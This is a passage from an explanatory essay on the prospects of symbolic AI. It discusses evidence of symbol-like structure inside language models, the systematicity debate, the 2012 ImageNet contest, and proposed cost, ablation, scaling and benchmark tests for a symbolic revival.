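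High accuracy alone would not show that the model uses the separate parts of this structure, so the researchers also edited them. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They also moved adjectives from one noun to another. Given "the economists stopped the polite tourists" and asked for the present tense, the edited model behaved as if the economists had been the polite ones. Edits like this worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a whole clause, which can force a verb to change from singular to plural, worked 96 per cent of the time. The average across 31 types of edit was 90 per cent.

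A claim about hidden symbols has to pass this sort of test. The researchers also found that changing a word usually required editing only that word's own vectors, while moving a word required editing the vectors of later words too. The model seems to store a word's identity in that word's own vectors and to spread the sentence's structure across the vectors of many words.

Another test by McCoy and colleagues bears directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint. They refitted their equations without certain combinations, as if the data had never included "John as lover". If a network stored that combination as a feature unrelated to any other, the remaining data could not predict its vector. The refitted equations predicted the withheld combinations far better than chance in nearly every case, so the networks build them from reusable parts. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

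These results depend heavily on the researchers' ideas about structure. For each task they wrote a procedure that assigns roles such as "adjective modifying the object", and the equation could detect only the roles they had specified. They could do this because grammarians, logicians and programmers had already described these domains. Nobody has a comparable list of roles for judging whether a remark was a joke. Even with the roles supplied, the work took over 3,000 hours on graphics processors for one model and six tasks.

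The equations also don't show how the model solves a problem, only how it represents one. GPT-OSS still did the arithmetic, and it might work out 7 + −6 × 3 by something like the rule that multiplication comes first, or by a method unfamiliar to mathematicians. McCoy and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how networks produce these vectors and how later steps use them.

### Nearly symbols

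The representations were not perfectly symbolic either. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model gives to the full stop at the end of the sentence. The program reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent from vectors produced by the fitted equation, although it had trained only on the model's own vectors. The researchers think the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the equation removes the noise.

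They take this as support for *limitivism*, their name for a view Smolensky has held since the 1980s, that networks come close to being symbol systems without ever quite being them. On this view, the difference may be useful, for instance in handling the many parts of language that don't follow neat rules. Such a network would escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, since it would be neither unstructured nor an exact implementation of the classical theory. But if the difference is only noise, Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call the network a slightly faulty symbol system.

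### Does systematic behaviour settle the matter?

A year earlier McCoy had helped to write a paper with a rather different emphasis. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argued that the abilities that once seemed to prove that human minds use symbols no longer do so, because modern networks have them too. Networks combine familiar ideas in new ways, as when an image generator draws a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. With suitable training, networks can also learn new rules from a few examples.

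Griffiths and colleagues still saw a role for symbols. They borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it uses to solve it. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problem well, while neural networks are an increasingly good account of the steps. For example, both people and language models let their beliefs about the world distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid. The 2026 results suggest otherwise, because they show symbolic structure in the representations the network uses while it works.

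*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) argues that the field has misunderstood the challenge. If a language had only four sentences, "a loves a", "a loves b", "b loves a" and "b loves b", a mind could store them as a list and behave perfectly systematically. But the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and nobody has just three. On this reading, the challenge is to explain systematic behaviour, so more evidence that networks behave systematically cannot answer it.

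Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that some of the behaviour was worse than it looked. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had reported in Nature that a small network could match human systematicity after practising on many tiny invented languages, in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave Lake and Baroni's best network 100 new strings of words in one such language, and tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one type of string, its accuracy was 62 per cent if the colour it had to generalise to was green, and 16 per cent if it was yellow. The network had practised operations that produce two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times.

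Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new strings, though people could almost certainly repeat a disc once. The network was also tiny by modern standards. Large language models depend much less on such details, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the renamed planning problems showed. The finding is good evidence against one claimed solution but weak evidence about today's best models.

Their point about explanation is stronger, and the discovery of tensor products inside networks answers only part of it. GPT-OSS does not seem to store its sentences as a list, but nothing in its design required it to build them from reusable parts. The parts therefore explain its systematicity only if we can also explain why training produced them. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge a related puzzle from earlier experiments, in which networks trained on the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence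 often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. They suggest that a network may learn to represent only the combinations in its training data, even if it represents all of those in the same orderly way.

If that is right, language models are systematic largely because they train on so much text that most words appear in most positions. This would be a poor explanation of why people are systematic, since they learn from far fewer words. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns a language from 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions.

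### Who would be right?

Finding symbols in a network that was not designed to use them is some of the best evidence yet for one half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, that intelligence requires symbols. The classical theory allows the symbols to be learned, since Fodor and Pylyshyn were neutral about whether symbols are innate. They also held that a classical machine needs explicit symbols but not explicit rules, so GPT-OSS could be one even though it contains no written rule for the passive.

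The evidence so far comes mostly from settings that favor symbols. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that require keeping track of what goes where, and the alphabetical networks dropped that information once they had no use for it. GPT-OSS learned from language, mathematics and code, which people produce using symbols. It may have absorbed the structure of its training data, which would be little evidence that intelligence in general needs that structure. A stronger test would be to look for symbols in networks that learn from video or from moving a robot.

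These findings would strengthen GOFAI in Haugeland's narrow sense, as a theory of human thinking, but not McCarthy's programme, because if a network learns the useful symbols through training, there is less reason to write them by hand.

Hidden symbols also lack the practical benefits of a rule base. The edits to GPT-OSS changed the model's representation of the question, replacing a 3 with an 8 in one sum, but did not correct its knowledge as deleting a bad rule would. The fitted equations also cannot replace a readable program that doctors could inspect, because they leave out how the model gets from the question to its answer.

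The findings could still change how people design networks. McCoy and colleagues think that learning as much as people do from as little data might require some built-in tendency towards symbols. Engineers could then build roles and fillers into a network from the start, as they built convolution into vision networks. This would supply only the format, and the network would still have to learn the content.

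## What would a revival have to show?

Neural networks were also out of favour before 2012, and how they gained acceptance shows what kind of evidence changes researchers' minds.

### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people have labelled by hand. A yearly contest used part of it from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. Every team trained on the same million or so photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers kept the correct answers for the test photographs secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

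The winner's error rate was 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million weights, which had an error rate of 16.4 per cent. The runner-up's was 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. The losing programs also learned from the photographs, so they were not rule-based. But they relied on visual features that people had designed, such as the directions of nearby edges, while the network learned its own.

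Most teams then switched to neural networks, and the winning error rate fell to 11.7 per cent in 2013 and 6.7 per cent in 2014. By 2017 it was 2.25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that neural networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had already won four computer vision contests in the previous 16 months, with much less effect. They think ImageNet's size explains part of the difference. The best-established contest of the time had 20 categories and about 20,000 images, so success there gave less reason to expect success elsewhere. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also predicted that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They already had a little evidence for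 this, because extra training photographs had cut their error rate to 15.3 per cent, and results did improve in this way over the next five years.

The result was hard to dismiss because rivals had agreed to the test and were trying to win, and the margin was too large to be luck. Anyone could copy the method, and it kept improving. Symbolic solvers have improved just as visibly in their own competitions, but success at satisfiability problems gives little reason to expect success at vision or conversation.

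### Six tests

A revival of symbolic AI would need evidence of similar quality. The table lists six tests and what would count on each side.

| Test | How to measure it | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Add up the cost of writing, checking, running and updating the rules, and compare it with the cheapest neural system that does the job equally well | The rules are cheaper at a realistic number of uses | The rules almost never pay for themselves |
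| Ablation | Replace the symbolic part with a simple or neural substitute on the same budget | Performance falls clearly | Little changes |
| Stronger model | Repeat the ablation with each new generation of neural networks | The gain lasts, at least on harder problems | The gain shrinks towards zero at every level of difficulty |
| Growth | Multiply the compute, or the number of rules, by ten several times | Errors keep falling | Improvement stops after a step or two |
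| Maintenance | Track the cost of updates for years while the subject changes and the rules cover more of it | Cost per case covered stays level or falls | Cost grows faster than coverage |
| Open-ended input | Score the rules on photographs or conversations that nobody prepared for them | They come close to neural networks | They stay far behind however long agents work on them |

### Counting the whole cost

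Written programs have a cost advantage if people use them often. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) compares two ways of automating tasks on websites. In its formulas, an agent that consults a language model at every step incurs model fees on every run, while one that uses the model once, to write a program, incurs them only once. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes rules for assessing company founders that cost the same in model fees for 1,000 founders as for 100,000.

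The number of runs needed to break even is the energy used to write the program divided by the energy saved on each run, and it varies widely. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) cites measurements of the energy that language models use to make programs more efficient. One very inefficient program went from 318 joules a run to 2.6 and saved as much energy as the model had used within 100 runs. Another program's energy use fell by about half, but it needed 220,324 runs to break even.

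Lou and colleagues spent $640 on GPT-5.2 to play 240 text games, or $2.67 each, and the games with extended reasoning must have cost at least that much. Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash played about as well for almost nothing, but each took about 89 rounds of revision to write. Suppose writing each program cost $100, which is probably too high, and a programmer spent five hours checking it at $100 an hour. The program would cost $600 and break even after about 225 games. Over 10,000 games, GPT-5.2 would cost $26,700 and the program still $600.

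If a later neural model plays equally well for one cent a game, the program must play 60,000 games to break even. If the rules of the game also change every month and each update costs $100, the program must play 10,000 games a month just to cover its updates, compared with 38 at the old price.

The cheapest neural alternative to written rules may be a small network trained for the one task, rather than a language model. Like the rules, it would cost almost nothing to run, so the rules would have to be cheaper to create, update or check.

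### Taking the symbolic part out

An ablation requires agreement on which part of the system is symbolic. Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is not purely neural, because at its centre is a 3,167-line program that matches patterns in a way he calls "straight out of classical symbolic AI". Claude Code would stop working without those lines, but it would also stop working without the code that displays text on the screen. If a system fails when a component is deleted, that only shows that the rest of the system was built around the component.

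A fairer test of the symbolic part would replace it with something else instead of just removing it. In geometry, choosing new points at random worked as well as AlphaGeometry's network once the symbolic engine was fast enough. Removing the network alone would not have shown this.

The rest of the system also has to stay the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three language models, each with minimal, improved and full versions of the code that turns a model into an agent. The full version checks every step and catches problems such as a failed edit or a test command that ran no tests. Its extra gains came mainly from those checks. GPT-5.4 cost the most with the minimal code, at $34 against $23 with the full version, while the cost of GLM-5.1 rose from $13 to $21. An ablation on one model could therefore give the wrong answer for another.

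Stronger models still sometimes benefit from such help. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol long documents to reason about, with and without the ability to open files and run code. On one set of tasks, these tools raised accuracy only from 94 to 96 per cent and doubled the cost. On another, finding the odd ones out in a packet of memos, they raised accuracy from 44 to 100 per cent and halved the cost, because the agent could check the whole packet with one short program. This is good evidence that language models benefit from running code, but weak evidence for classical AI, because a script that compares memos does not search or reason as a solver does.

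The 94 per cent result also limits what the test can show, because a nearly perfect model has little room to improve. Researchers should keep making the problems larger until the unaided model fails, then see whether the solver still succeeds.

### Growth and upkeep

Lv and colleagues show a good way to test whether agent-written programs hold up at larger sizes. Their agents developed tour-planning programs on maps of about 5,000 to 19,000 cities. After the agents had stopped changing the programs, a separate evaluator ran them on maps that were all larger. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed by tuning its program to the examples. To test whether results keep improving with more agent labour, researchers would need to repeat the exercise with ten and a hundred times as much. HAGeo's modest gain from four times as many attempts suggests that some symbolic systems would level off quickly.

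Maintenance is harder to test because it takes time. Researchers could speed up the test by giving an agent a real record of changes, such as ten years of a company's product catalogue or a country's tax rules, one month at a time. After each update, they would record the cost of running the agent, how many old rules it had to change, and how many previously working cases now failed. For comparison, a second agent could retrain a neural network on the same changes.

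A revival would have to be judged on more than its number of rules, because XCON's trouble came from rules that interfered with one another. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Codex had to simplify its Atari programs after every new best score and check that the score had not dropped. This routine might limit interference between rules, but only a test on a subject that changes would show whether it does.

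### Photographs and conversation

For images, *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) has a design that others could copy. Segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to something such as an organ or a tumour. Four coding agents wrote programs for this without human help, in 91 runs. In 40 runs they could use only classical methods, in 39 they could train neural networks from scratch, and in the rest they could use an already trained network. The standard for comparison was a specialist neural network. The agents had four hours in the classical runs and eight when training from scratch, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the extra time. Medical scans are also much more uniform than holiday photographs, so the results may not carry over to other images.

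Another experiment tests whether a language model can write down what it knows about seeing. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of small networks directly, with no training. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, these networks were right 21 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The results stayed in that range when Claude looked at 192 example pictures per category. In a related setup, ordinary training with 45,000 labelled pictures reached 58.7 per cent. Claude wasn't allowed to analyse the pictures with code, as a coding agent would, and weights are not readable rules, but the low accuracy still fits Dreyfus's argument about skills whose elements have no names. To work, the method would need inputs that a language model can name, unlike pixels.

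Human judges would have to assess how well a revived system converses. Yu's evaluation of MYCIN is a reasonable template for this. The judges would rate anonymous replies from a rule-based program, a language model and a person. They would also have to choose the topics, because the program's developers could otherwise prepare answers in advance.

### Bets

In 2022, after Elon Musk said that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on five specific predictions, according to The Next Web (2022). Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

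In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, but AI has improved a great deal since.

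The terms are sensible. A panel of judges decides, each task is limited to roughly $1 million in compute and ten person-weeks of work, and ten completely separate systems don't count. A test of a revival could use the same limits to exclude a rule base that took years to build for one task.

But the bet won't settle whether AI needs symbols, because it covers what AI can do and not how it works. One task requires AI to translate mathematical proofs from 20 papers in different fields into a form that a computer can check, and to succeed on all 20. Models can already do this for some long proofs in about a day. If AI passes, Brundage gets the point, even though the proof checker is the kind of symbolic program Marcus wants AI to use.

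ImageNet, which Weng has doubts about, would be a better test of machine-written rules. Coding agents would have to write a readable program, with no neural network inside it, that matches the 2012 network's 16.4 per cent error rate on all 1,000 categories. The test would need to define "readable" beforehand, or a program containing millions of unexplained numbers could pass.

### Are benchmarks fair judges?

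Dotan and Milli object that a contest like ImageNet favors some methods over others. It rewarded accuracy when data and computing power were plentiful, the conditions in which neural networks do best, and the networks' victory made such contests more common. At the time, networks did less well at logical and causal reasoning. A contest that also counted energy use, privacy or how easily people could understand the program might have had a different winner.

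Advocates of symbolic AI can fairly ask for tests that provide little data, or that give credit for programs people can check. They should choose the tests before they know the results, and pick ones that neural-network researchers also want to win. The right benchmark may not look important at first. In 2010 the ImageNet competition was a minor event attached to the older contest, and critics had asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects when programs could not recognise one well.

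### A niche or a general route

A symbolic program that fills a useful niche has to pass only some of these tests. If it controls a liquid film or schedules trucks, it should be cheaper over its lifetime than a neural alternative, and its symbolic part should contribute materially to its performance. It doesn't have to understand conversation. Senator thinks promising AI technologies usually end up this way, as one component among several in larger systems.

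To support the claim that symbolic AI is a route to general intelligence, a revival would have to pass all of these tests. Growth and open-ended input matter most, because the classical programs did worst there. If coding agents wrote a rule base that passed every test, it would be strong evidence for Newell and Simon's claim that a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence, but its knowledge would have come from a neural network. To show that the classical research programme could have succeeded by itself, a symbolic system would have to keep acquiring new knowledge without a neural network, which is where AM, EURISKO and Cyc all stalled.
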